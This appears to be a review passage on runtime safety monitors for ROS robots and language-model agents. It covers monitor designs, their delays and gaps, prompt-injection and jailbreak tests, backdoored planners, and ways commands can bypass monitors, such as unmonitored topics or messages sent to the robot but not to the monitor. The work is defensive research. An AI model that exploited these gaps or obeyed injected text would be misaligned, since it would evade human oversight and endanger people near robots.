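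A compiler then selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint and fills in the substances and thresholds. It rejects any form that it can't turn into a working monitor. While the robot runs, ordinary code compares each proposed action with the contents, volume and temperature of the containers and passes, changes or blocks it. The language model's translation is complete before the robot moves, so a person can inspect it first.

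The researchers expanded 203 rules into 812 labelled examples by paraphrasing, and used these for training and testing. On rules from a kind of source absent from training, the best version scored 79.4 out of 100 at identifying which actions a rule applies to, but reproduced the exact condition only 23.1 percent of the time.

The abstract reports a drop in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. This compares two translators, the model before fine-tuning and the best LabGuard version. Monitors were running in both cases, so the figures do not compare a robot with monitors to one without. The unsafe events also come from LabGuard's own log, as do the 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode that Yang and colleagues report for 14 simulated laboratory tasks. An accident that no rule covers may not appear in that log. The results on those 14 tasks are better evidence that the monitors rarely interfere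 with the robot's work, because LabGuard changed less than half a percent of control steps and the average success rate did not fall on any task.

Two other tests, also run without a physical robot, give better evidence of how well the monitors protect. The first replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios. Monitors compiled from hand-labelled rules caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios, those from the best translator caught 41, and those from simple text patterns caught 34. The best translator's monitors also raised seven false alarms.

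In the second test, a weak policy had to pour liquid in a scenario designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. With all of LabGuard switched on, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, and the success rate rose from 10 to 40 percent. In this test the researchers ran every recording through the same compiled checker afterwards, including those made without LabGuard, so the counts are comparable. Most of the improvement did not depend on chemistry, because a filter that limits speed, workspace and joint positions achieved 0.9 violations per episode and 30 percent success by itself. The filter is loosely modelled on barrier functions but lacks their guarantees.

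### When the rule omits the hazard

Even the hand-labelled rules missed 16 of the 70 unsafe scenarios. Catching them would have required checks LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat, so better translation would not have helped.

The speed limit near people also has a gap if $v$ is only the speed of the robot's base. A robot that stands still and swings its arm at someone's head then satisfies the limit with a score of 0.3. The definition of speed has to include every part that can hit someone. Schneider described the same difficulty in software. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send one, and some of those may be hard to find.

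Having people read the rules is weak protection. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether given STL rules would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve the rules, and were wrong more often than right when a rule allowed the team to lose, which is the kind of fault a reviewer is there to catch. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident, and putting the formulas into indented English made no significant difference. Only 13 of the 62 knew formal methods well, and a team reviewing rules for its own robot may do better than people judging an unfamiliar game.

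As one remedy, Schneider suggests trying the rule on particular scenarios. For the speed limit, an installer could list the ways the robot might injure someone nearby and calculate the score for each. A positive score for the swinging arm would expose the gap.

### When the monitor's data are wrong

A complete rule still fails if the monitor has false information. If the detector misses the person in the third sample and reports 5 m of free space, the score becomes 4 instead of −0.1. LabGuard depends on an accurate record of what each container holds, which is easy to obtain in a simulator. On a real bench, someone might fill a beaker with the wrong liquid, and the monitor would then approve a dangerous mixture.

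A monitor can allow for some of this error. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that receive only images and use a neural network to estimate the quantities in a rule. They calculated an error margin by comparing the network's estimates with known values from earlier runs. The monitor subtracts this margin from the estimated score and certifies the moment as safe only if the result is zero or more. For example, a person at an estimated 1.1 m from a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second gives a score of 0.1. With an error margin of 0.2, the result is −0.1, so the monitor would not certify that moment and the robot should slow down.

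Hoxha and colleagues tested two designs on 567 recorded driving scenarios from Waymo, which they redrew as small overhead images. They set the margin so that the corrected score would be too high at no more than 10 percent of randomly chosen moments. For a safety rule that held 96 percent of the time, one design certified 85 percent of moments as safe, and 98.5 percent of those certifications were correct. But it also certified as safe 31.9 percent of the moments when the vehicle was breaking the rule. The 10 percent limit applies to all moments together, so a monitor can stay well within it and still miss a large share of violations when violations are rare.

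The researchers also tried a wider margin, meant to hold for an entire episode with 90 percent probability. This eliminated the wrong certifications, but the same design now certified only 52 percent of moments. A robot that slowed down whenever its monitor did not certify the moment would be slow almost half the time, mostly unnecessarily.

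## Watching and intercepting messages with runtime monitors

A program can apply a rule only if it receives the messages the rule refers to. Researchers have built runtime monitors that only listen to messages, and others that relay them, holding each one until a check is complete.

### Getting between two nodes

In the first version of ROS, a central program called the Master gave each subscriber the network address of the publisher it wanted. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) used this to insert monitors without changing any node. It put a substitute, RVMaster, at the network port that nodes used to reach the Master, and hid the real Master behind a firewall. When a subscriber requested a publisher's address, RVMaster returned the address of a monitor instead.

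The test robot, an unmanned ground vehicle called LandShark, had a paintball gun that it could point at itself. A monitor read the angle of the gun turret on one topic and dropped trigger messages on another unless the latest angle was safe. The published rule treats the gun as unsafe until the first angle report arrives. But it sets no age limit on reports, so if they stopped, the monitor would keep using the last one. Monitors could also change a message, for example to reduce an acceleration that might tip the vehicle over.

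Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages in a system with a little over ten nodes. All monitors ran in one process, and Huang and colleagues warned that this might not scale to many nodes. RVMaster could also restrict which senders could publish to a topic, but it identified them by IP address, which does not distinguish two programs on the same computer. This restriction would therefore be little help against a language-model agent running on the robot itself.

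ROS 2 has no Master to replace. *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that works in both ROS 1 and ROS 2, inserting monitors by renaming topics. Suppose one node publishes to `chatter` and another subscribes to it. ROSMonitoring edits the file that launches the first node so that the node publishes to `chatter_mon` instead, which breaks the direct connection. The monitor subscribes to `chatter_mon` and republishes acceptable messages on `chatter`.

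Renaming redirects only programs started from the edited file. Any other program that can publish to `chatter` still reaches the subscriber directly. Intercepting every message therefore also requires access control on the original topic, which matters most with coding agents.

The monitor converts each message to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to a separate program, the oracle, which checks it against the rule and returns a verdict. An integrator can therefore switch to a different rule language without changing the robot's software. In logging mode the monitor only records what it receives, while in filter mode it drops messages that break the rule. In a simulation of the Curiosity Mars rover, the filter discarded commands with a speed setting above 10 for turns or 15 for driving straight. The researchers had chosen these limits by trial to keep the rover from rolling over.

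### Services and the order of messages

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extended ROSMonitoring to services. The monitor checks a service call when the request arrives and again when the server responds. Checking the request matters more for safety, because the server has usually done what the client asked by the time it responds.

They also found that a correct rule can give wrong verdicts if messages arrive in the wrong order. Messages on one topic normally arrive in the order they were published, but messages on different topics may not. In a test with a drone's battery software, status reports often reached the monitor before the battery readings they were based on, so in every run the monitor frequently reported violations that had not occurred.

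The remedy is to hold messages until at least one has arrived on every ordered topic and service, then release the earliest. In the battery test this removed all the wrong verdicts, but messages had to wait for the rarest kind, so battery readings piled up until the charge fell to 40 percent and triggered the next service request. Velocity commands can't be delayed like that. Ordering can also halt the robot's software if the monitor holds back a message that another program needs before it can send the one the monitor is waiting for. The 2024 version offered ordering only for ROS 1.

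### Checks on request

A monitor can affect what a robot does without intercepting messages. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns a specification written in RTLola, a language for rules about streams of measurements, into a ROS 2 node. The adapter finds the topics that the specification needs, subscribes to them and reports an error if one is missing. Other programs can then request a verdict through a service.

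The researchers flew it on a six-rotor drone that used a neural network to detect people near its landing site. The tests used mannequins instead of people. For each detection, the vision software sent the monitor the position of a box in the camera image. The monitor checked whether a simpler algorithm had, within the last 200 milliseconds, found an object in that box in the laser scanner's depth image. If not, the vision software marked the detection as false.

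This arrangement adds no delay to any command, but it works only if the program that requests a verdict also acts on it. A monitor can also introduce errors of its own. This one was meant to remove false alarms, but it would reject a correct detection if the laser-based algorithm missed a real person. Baumeister and colleagues show a confirmed pair of detections and a rejected false one, but give no error rates. Their conversion between the two images is valid only within a certain range of altitudes.

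### Following one goal through a ROS action

ROS actions are harder to monitor than topics or services because a single job produces messages across three services and two topics. With the extension of ROSMonitoring that Paltrinieri and Ferrando published in November 2026, the integrator names the action once in a configuration file, and the tool generates monitoring code for all five.

ROS 2 gives every goal a unique identifier, which the monitor uses to match messages about the same goal. Progress and status reports contain the identifier. For a response to a service request, the monitor takes the identifier from the request. The monitor also keeps a list of accepted goals, so a rule can depend on whether the robot is driving.

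When the client sends a goal, the monitor first submits the request to the oracle. If the request breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and sends the client a refusal in the server's name, so that the client isn't left waiting for a response. Otherwise, the monitor forwards the request, and the server accepts or declines it. The monitor then submits the server's response to the oracle as well.

A violation at this second check needs a different reaction if the server has accepted the goal, because the robot may already be moving. The monitor must send a cancellation with the goal's identifier, wait for that call to finish, and then report to the client that the server refused the goal. The table shows how Paltrinieri and Ferrando handle violations at each point and what happens to the robot.

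| Message that breaks the rule | What the monitor does | Consequence for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Refuses it without contacting the server | No movement starts |
| Server's acceptance | Cancels the goal and reports a refusal to the client | Movement may have begun and continues until the server stops it |
| Progress or status report | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the report | Movement continues until the server stops it |
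| Request for the result | Returns "status unknown" | The goal continues |
| Result | Reports the goal as aborted | None, since the work is normally over |
| Cancellation request | Rejects it | The goal continues |
| Response to a cancellation | Repeats the cancellation and reports a rejection to the client | The server may still stop the goal |

A rule that rejects cancellations would keep a robot moving after someone had tried to stop it, so an integrator would need a very good reason to write one.

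Cancelling a goal is also weaker than refusing it. According to teaching material from ZettaScale Labs, a cancellation request doesn't stop an action immediately, because the server decides how to handle it. The arm might therefore still be slowing down after the client has received a message saying that the server refused the goal. The check should come before acceptance whenever the request contains enough information to judge the goal.

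### Three rules for a base and an arm

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the extension on a simulated mobile manipulator, a Husky wheeled base that carries a Kinova arm and gripper. Nav2 drives the base, and a separate package, MoveIt 2, plans the arm's movements. Neither has complete information about what the other is doing. Three rules, written in temporal logic, connect them:

- Navigation may start only when the arm is in one of two compact positions, one for travelling empty and one for carrying an object.
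- The arm may not start a new trajectory while a navigation goal is active.
- The gripper may not start to open while a navigation goal is active.

In the first scenario, the arm was folded and the base set off on a five-metre drive, during which a program requested an arm movement. Without the monitor, the arm moved during the drive. When the monitor was running, it refused the request before it reached the arm's controller, and the base continued to its destination.

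In the second scenario, the robot picked up a box and started another five-metre drive. After two metres, a program sent a request to open the gripper. The unmonitored robot dropped the box, but the monitored one held on to it and kept driving.

A check on a single topic can easily miss both conflicts, because each command is harmless by itself. The scenarios show the mechanism working on only these two conflicts. Neither scenario tried to start navigation with the arm in a forbidden position, so the first rule never had to refuse anything. The rules also leave gaps. Paltrinieri and Ferrando give the example of a robot that has finished grasping a fixed handle. No arm action is active any more, but driving away could still be dangerous.

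### How much delay a check adds

Every check in filter mode takes time, and the amount depends heavily on traffic. Ferrando and colleagues measured this in 2020 with ten nodes publishing to ten topics and a rule that every message satisfied. At 1,000 messages per second in total, the delay was below a millisecond. At 5,000, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, while ten monitors, one per topic, cut the overhead to about 9 percent. At 10,000, even ten monitors could not keep up.

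The bottleneck was the exchange with the oracle, which handles messages one at a time to preserve their order. Splitting the work among several monitors helps if each rule concerns one topic, but a rule that compares speed with distance still needs both streams in the same place.

The 2026 benchmark measured whole ROS actions. For each goal, a server computed a short Fibonacci sequence, reporting its progress after each step and returning the sequence at the end. Paltrinieri and Ferrando varied the number of client–server pairs from 1 to 20, the number of goals per pair from 1 to 20, and the sequence length from 2 to 20. They ran each of the 7,600 combinations five times without the monitor and five times with it, using an oracle that approved everything.

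Runs with the monitor took a median of 6.52 times as long as runs without it. The test actions were extremely short, so almost any fixed delay would look large by comparison. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.877 seconds without the monitor, or about 2 milliseconds each.

The added time is more useful for planning. With one client–server pair, it grew almost in proportion to the number of actions, by about 5 to 8 milliseconds for each further action. An extra 8 milliseconds would slow a 30-second drive by less than 0.03 percent. A real drive would produce many more progress reports for the monitor to check, but those checks don't delay the wheels.

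Across all numbers of pairs and goals, the median time that monitoring added to each action rose from 5.45 milliseconds for sequences of length 2 to 16.80 milliseconds for sequences of length 20. Longer sequences produce both more messages and larger ones, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects. An integrator can reduce the added time by monitoring only the parts of an action that a rule needs.

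Some of the delay comes from the tool's design. In *Adaptive Bridge*, Puwar and Thangaraju (2026) measured a relay that forwards ROS 2 messages without sending them to an oracle. The relay raised the median delay from 0.65 to 1.07 milliseconds, an increase of about 0.4 milliseconds. A ROSMonitoring action involves at least four service messages as well as status reports, so 5 milliseconds comes to roughly 1 millisecond per message. The computers and message types differed, but the comparison suggests that converting messages to text and waiting for a separate program cause much of the delay. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to test a C++ version with the oracle built into the monitor.

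All messages that pass through one monitor share a single connection to the oracle and are handled in turn, so an urgent cancellation could wait behind progress reports from several active goals. The benchmark ran only one goal at a time, so it doesn't measure this delay, which matters for safety.

### Monitoring a real robot

A working robot may have hundreds of topics, many more than a test program. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues tested their intrusion prevention system, RIPS, on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot performed a receptionist task from the RoboCup@Home competition, leading guests to a living room, introducing them and offering them a seat. The software had more than 56 nodes and 213 topics.

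RIPS listens passively and responds to a violation by switching the robot to another operating mode, such as one with the camera off. It refreshes its list of active nodes and their connections every half second by default.

The researchers first planned to subscribe to every topic, but gave up the idea because it slowed the network and the robot's other programs too much. A single topic, a stream of three-dimensional points from the depth camera, was enough to slow down the whole application. The camera also offers the same images in several formats on different topics. A normal program needs only one format, but a monitor that subscribes to everything makes the camera's software deliver them all.

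RIPS therefore lets the administrator list topics to include or leave out. These lists determine what the monitor can detect, so they need as much care as the rules. Leaving out a camera stream is reasonable if no rule uses it, but if the administrator leaves out a rarely used command topic because it seemed unimportant, the monitor can't check commands sent on it.

In one experiment, a node meant only to record video sent the robot towards a restricted part of the room. RIPS did not inspect ROS actions directly, so the rule checked whether the recorder had subscribed to the navigation action's progress reports, which it had no reason to do. This identified the program at fault but not the destination. A monitor that intercepts the goal could check both before the robot moved.

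Over ten runs, RIPS took an average of 0.832 seconds to switch the robot to the restricted mode. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the TIAGo would travel 1.25 metres in that time. The robot did not reach the restricted area in the experiment, but braking at 1 metre per second squared after the switch would add another 1.1 metres. Some runs were also slower than the average, with a standard deviation of 0.155 seconds.

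Another experiment measured how much the number of monitored topics affects the reaction time. The recorder published a text message containing malicious code, and RIPS had to find the code and halt the robot. The table gives the median times that Soriano-Salvador and colleagues measured, with the distance the robot would travel in that time at top speed.

| Topics monitored | Interval for refreshing the list of nodes | Median reaction time | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
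|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the message | 0.1 s | 0.155 s | 0.23 m |
| Only the one with the message | 0.5 s | 0.324 s | 0.49 m |
| All except two camera topics | 0.1 s | 1.094 s | 1.64 m |
| All except two camera topics | 0.5 s | 1.193 s | 1.79 m |

The researchers put the worst case at less than 3 metres, but the mean of 3.8 seconds they report for the third row would give 5.7 metres. That mean may be a misprint, because ten positive times averaging 3.8 seconds can't have the reported standard deviation of 23 seconds. Either way, ten runs per setting are too few to establish a worst case.

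RIPS has the same bottleneck as ROSMonitoring. It consists of two programs that exchange messages as text, and in a separate benchmark this exchange took far longer than evaluating the rules. Combining the two programs would help with this, but not with the load that comes from subscribing to too many topics.

These reaction times are short enough to limit how long an intruder can watch through the camera, or to keep a robot out of a room some distance away, but too long to protect someone standing a metre in front of the robot.

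### Why a listener must receive every message

A monitor that misses messages can approve dangerous requests and refuse harmless ones. Suppose the gripper may not open during navigation. If the monitor misses the message that navigation has started, it will approve a request to open the gripper, and if it misses the message that navigation has ended, it will keep refusing such requests. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) makes the general point that treating an incomplete record as complete can hide real violations and produce false ones.

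A filter has some protection against missing commands, because a command that never reaches the filter never reaches the robot either. A listener, however, can miss a command that the robot acts on. ROS 2 commonly sends each subscriber a separate copy of a message, so the robot may receive its copy while the monitor's is lost. A program under an intruder's control might also deliberately send a command to the robot but not to the monitor.

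For this reason, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues require messages to reach the monitor. The robot's network must use multicast, in which the sender transmits a message once for all subscribers, and they assume that each message reaches either every subscriber or none. They also require the ROS 2 security functions to be switched on and enforced, because rules about who sent a message are of little use if senders can use false names. They consider it pointless to run RIPS unless both conditions are met.

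Multicast prevents a sender from choosing among the recipients, but a slow monitor can still fall behind and lose messages that the robot's other programs receive in time. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor that can leave its verdict undetermined when messages are late or missing. Someone still has to decide whether the robot should keep moving while the verdict is unknown.

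ROS 2 also has a "reliable" setting, which can delay the robot because the publisher keeps each message until every subscriber has confirmed it. Puwar and Thangaraju tested a publisher that sent 30 laser scans per second to two subscribers, one with a good connection and one with a simulated bad wireless link. With Fast DDS, the default middleware, unconfirmed messages filled the publisher's memory. The publisher slowed to between 19 and 21 scans per second, and the slowest 5 percent of messages to the subscriber with the good connection arrived at least 11 to 15 seconds late. A monitor on a remote laptop could cause the same delays, so a monitor that needs reliable delivery should run on the robot or on a computer wired to it.

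Extra subscribers can cause losses too. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ros2probe* that when each subscriber gets its own copy, an extra subscriber adds traffic equal to the message size times the message rate. When the link was full, conventional monitoring tools caused the robot's real subscriber to lose 38.5 percent of its messages. The monitor and the real subscriber also lost different messages, so a recording could lack a command the robot had received or contain one it hadn't.

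Their alternative copies packets as they pass through the computer's network interface, without subscribing to anything, so the publisher sends nothing extra. In their tests, the tool detected every message that the real subscriber had lost. But it can only observe, and it needs unencrypted traffic. RIPS requires encryption, so an integrator can't simply move RIPS's heaviest topics to this method.

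## Allowing or refusing requests from a language model

A check in a language-model agent's tool interface can block a request and return a reason that the model can use in its next attempt.

### Permitted interfaces and speed limits

ROSClaw, which Cardenas and colleagues published in March 2026, runs a hook before every tool call that passes the call to a validator. The validator is ordinary code that applies two kinds of rules. The first is an allowlist, which names the only topics, services and ROS actions that the model may use. On the wheeled test robot, a TurtleBot3, the model could publish to the velocity topic, send goals to Nav2 and read the sensors, but it could not call services or change parameters. The second limits the speeds in velocity commands. If a command is too fast, the validator refuses it instead of reducing the speed.

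ROSClaw includes forbidden interfaces in the list it puts in the model's prompt, so its allowlist has to block interfaces that the model can name. When ROSClaw refuses a request, it sends the model a structured reason, and the model can then plan again. It also logs every request, including those that never moved the robot, with the model's latest observation and the verdict.

When the model sends a navigation goal instead of a velocity, the validator checks only that the model is allowed to use that ROS action, and leaves the path and speed to Nav2. An optional guard refuses forward motion if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 cm. Enforcing restricted areas would need further rules.

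### What four models asked for

Cardenas and colleagues tested the check with ten prompts that encouraged the model to break the rules, such as "Go as fast as you can." They gave each prompt ten times to each of four models on the TurtleBot3.

| Model | Prompts with at least one refused request | Refused requests per prompt | Typical excess when too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
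| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 | 1.57 times |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance, but the wider spread among the four models could not. Newer models have superseded all four, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today. Grover's more recent tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a check is still needed.

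No forbidden command reached the robot. However, the researchers counted a request as forbidden only if the validator refused it, so the experiment would have missed any dangerous request that the validator wrongly allowed. The result shows that refusing a request prevents the command from reaching the robot, but not that the rules cover every danger.

### Visible limits and repeated refusals

A second experiment tested whether telling the model its limits helps. Using GPT-5.2, Cardenas and colleagues compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both enforced the same limits throughout, but the model's instructions included them in only half of the runs. When the instructions included the limits, the share of prompts that led to a refusal fell from 12 to 9 percent in ROSClaw and from 22 to 14 percent in ROSA.

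With 100 prompts per condition, chance could explain either difference. Still, showing the limits adds almost no overhead, and the completion rate on ordinary tasks was slightly higher in both frameworks. Avoiding a refusal also saves a model turn.

Explaining a refusal helps only if the model acts on the explanation. In 19 percent of all failures on ordinary tasks, the model kept sending a command that ROSClaw had already refused. These loops made up 4 percent of Claude's failures and 31 percent of Llama 4's. ROSClaw had no limit on retries, but the researchers plan to add one that would trigger a fallback or an emergency stop. An installer should choose a fallback that suits the robot.

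### Asking instead of refusing

Some requests are unclear rather than forbidden. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, describe a voice-controlled arm mounted on a wheelchair whose check can accept a request, refuse it or ask a question. A language model turns the user's speech into a short record that names the object and the destination. Ordinary code then applies five checks in order:

1. The request has the right form and uses a supported function.
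2. The object and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. The task is authorised, and the arm has been trained for it.
4. The controller is ready, the object is visible and nobody has interrupted the arm.
5. Step size, speed and reach are within their limits.

"Bring that" fails the second check, so the system asks which object the user means. It refuses requests that fail in other ways. If a request passes, a VLA moves the arm, using the fixed instruction it was trained on for that task instead of the user's own words. This keeps unexpected language away from the VLA, which is the hardest part of the system to inspect.

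One of the researchers spoke 60 test commands, 20 of which were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system handled 55 correctly. Xiao and Cossovich don't say whether any of the five errors would have moved the arm, which matters more for safety than the number of errors. Even when the system accepts a request, the arm may not move correctly. It completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps.

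### A safe route to the wrong room

A robot can obey every physical limit and still do something that nobody authorised. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103, and the language model changes the destination. The new route involves no collision or excessive speed, so a purely physical check would allow it.

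AuthGuard-R compares each action with a mission that the operator has approved. Software turns the operator's request into a structured record that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits, and the expiry time. The operator then confirms this record and signs it digitally. The language model can propose ways to carry out the mission, but any change to the record would invalidate the signature.

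The system also labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the model itself. Only the operator or a supervisor may set the destination. Text from the camera can inform the plan but can't change the mission, so in the hospital, AuthGuard-R would refuse the trip to Station 103. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission. A separate safety check must also approve each action before the robot carries it out.

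Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions designed to be physically safe. The safety check alone allowed all 11, while the two checks together refused all of them and allowed seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials in which text or speech from an untrusted source tried to change the mission.

| Planning model | Trials | Unauthorised actions proposed | Refused by AuthGuard-R |
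|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 | 86 |

The check refused all 109 unauthorised actions, even though the planners differed greatly. In an early run, however, AuthGuard-R allowed an unjustified return to base because the mission record lacked the condition that the robot should return only if its battery was low. After the researchers added the condition, the system refused the same action. An operator's signature proves that they approved the record, but the record may still not match what they meant.

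These tests used symbolic actions, with no ROS 2 robot or physics simulator. They included only seven legitimate actions, far too few to estimate how often the check would wrongly stop the robot. On a real robot, the check would depend on correct positions and object identities. If the robot mistook Station 103 for Station 101, the check would allow the delivery. AuthGuard-R also can't protect against a harmful mission from an authorised operator. If an operator signed an instruction to put a knife in a toy basket, the robot would have permission to do it.

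### Letting a model write the rules

Detecting that kind of harm requires judgement about what an action means. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which uses a second language model for that judgement and formal logic for enforcement. The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone. While the robot operates, the second model applies these rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes specific constraints in temporal logic. For example, if the map shows a person in one area, the model may write a constraint that forbids driving there.

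An algorithm then checks the planner's proposed actions against the safety constraints. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the constraints instead of the plan. The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's request, so a manipulative request can't directly influence it.

The tests of RoboGuard used seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and hitting a bystander. The researchers wrote ten versions of each and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per prompting method. When an automated tool wrote prompts to overcome the planner's refusals, the system without RoboGuard produced unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent, and the robot could still complete all ten safe tasks. When the tool could also observe RoboGuard's internal state,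 the rate of unsafe plans rose to 5.2 percent.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful prompts and allowed all ten safe tasks. The harmful prompts were five versions each of seven behaviours, so they were not independent tests. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 percent.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the algorithm always enforces the constraints it receives. The remaining failures came from constraints that the model omitted or got wrong, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The constraints also depend on the map. In one demonstration, RoboGuard had no constraint about people until the robot found someone and added that person to the map.

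### Using a model as the judge

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a language model give the verdict. One threat it considers is a planner with a hidden trigger, which behaves normally until a particular input makes it add harmful steps. It cites *Robo-Troj* (2025), an earlier study of this threat by several of the same researchers, for the finding that a trigger can make a kitchen robot's planner suggest cutting someone's hands.

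The harm may be spread over several harmless-looking steps. Pouring detergent into a glass is harmless if the glass then goes to the sink, but not if the robot later empties it into a coffee maker. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and examines the plan one action at a time. If the judge approves an action, a second call to a language model updates the record of each object's location and contents. If the judge finds an action harmful, the robot stops.

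To test this, the researchers took 750 household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they had written. In the easiest cases the harmful steps were consecutive, and in the hardest at least five ordinary steps separated them. Six language models judged the plans, and the table gives results for three. The first figure in each pair is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

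| Judge | Whole plan at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% caught, 90% of alarms correct | 92% caught, 81% correct |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% caught, 96% correct | 86% caught, 75% correct |
| Grok-3-mini | 96% caught, 93% correct | 95% caught, 69% correct |

For these models, the more elaborate step-by-step method mostly added false alarms. They flagged the robot for approaching a bin before throwing anything away, or for discarding clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The other three models were weaker at judging whole plans, catching 51 to 79 percent of the harmful ones, and the step-by-step method helped them considerably. An installer therefore can't assume that a method that helps one model will help another. All six models are well behind current ones, so the method would need new tests with any newer model.

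The share of alarms that are correct would probably be much lower in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. If one plan in 1,000 were harmful and the judge wrongly objected to 5 percent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every harmful plan. Altaweel and colleagues also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, which threw away a container of medicine, but this demonstration did not measure how well PROTEA prevents such harm.

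### When conditions change after approval

Checking a request only before the robot moves can't protect someone who walks into its path a moment later. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime governance layer, which supervises the robot throughout a task. The layer checks whether the agent may use a skill and whether the requested values are acceptable, then monitors the robot while it works. It can also ask a person for approval, start a recovery procedure and record what happened. In the paper's example, the layer allows a robot to grasp an object in a shared workspace at reduced speed and force, and pauses it when someone comes near.

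In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions before they began. Simplified imitations of RoboGuard and another filter stopped the same share because they used the same initial checks. The imitations detected none of the violations that arose during movement, while the full layer detected 61.3 percent.

Qin and colleagues set the probability of detection in advance, at 60 percent on average, so this second figure mostly reproduces the number they put into the simulation and does not measure a real detector. The layer detected only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close, partly because it checked for people only in its setting for shared spaces. That choice would be dangerous if someone entered a supposedly empty area.

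The paper also proves that no request can bypass the layer, but the proof assumes that the layer is the only channel to the robot, which is difficult for an installer to establish.

### Fixed rules or a second model

Fixed rules are easier to predict than a language model. They return the same verdict whenever the request and the robot's state are the same, and an engineer can trace the reason. A model's verdict may change with the wording of its instructions or when its supplier updates it. RoboGuard enforces constraints predictably, but a model writes those constraints, so their content is not predictable.

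A model can cover dangers that nobody listed. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) compares an allowlist with model review for software agents. The allowlist covers only risks that show up as an unapproved web domain or software package, while a second model reviews the whole effect of a tool call. An allowlist for a robot would miss a knife in a toy basket for the same reason.

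Fixed rules can also cover sequences of commands. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a check that compares a software agent's tool calls with a graph of the planned steps. It blocks calls to tools that aren't in the plan and calls made too early. A similar check could keep a delivery robot's gripper closed until the robot arrives. If the plan were wrong, the check could block or allow the wrong commands.

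Fixed rules are also much faster than a language model. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a two-stage check for OpenClaw, the agent software that ROSClaw runs on. The fixed rules take 0.1 milliseconds, and a small language model takes about 800 milliseconds. PROTEA needs two model calls for each approved action, so at 800 milliseconds per call, a 20-step plan would take 32 seconds to check.

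A second model also adds less protection than its test results suggest if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous request in 2 percent of tasks, and a judge misses 10 percent of dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, a dangerous request gets through in 0.2 percent of tasks. But if half of the dangerous requests come from an error that the judge also makes, and it misses all of those and 10 percent of the rest, a dangerous request gets through in 1.1 percent of tasks.

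Published tests give some reason to expect different models to make the same mistakes. In the PROTEA experiment, all six judges were worst at recognising the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone thrown in the bin. The judges' developers included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, so choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee different weaknesses. The experiment also used harmful steps that people had designed, so it gives little evidence of how well a model would catch errors it might have made itself.

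Using the same model to plan and to check can still be useful. RoboGuard used GPT-4o both to plan and to write constraints, and it stopped most harmful plans because the second copy received different information. Grover's check also relied on a single model, questioning GPT-6 Astra before the first motion. Separating the checking copy from the user's request protects against manipulation, but it doesn't help when both copies lack the same knowledge.

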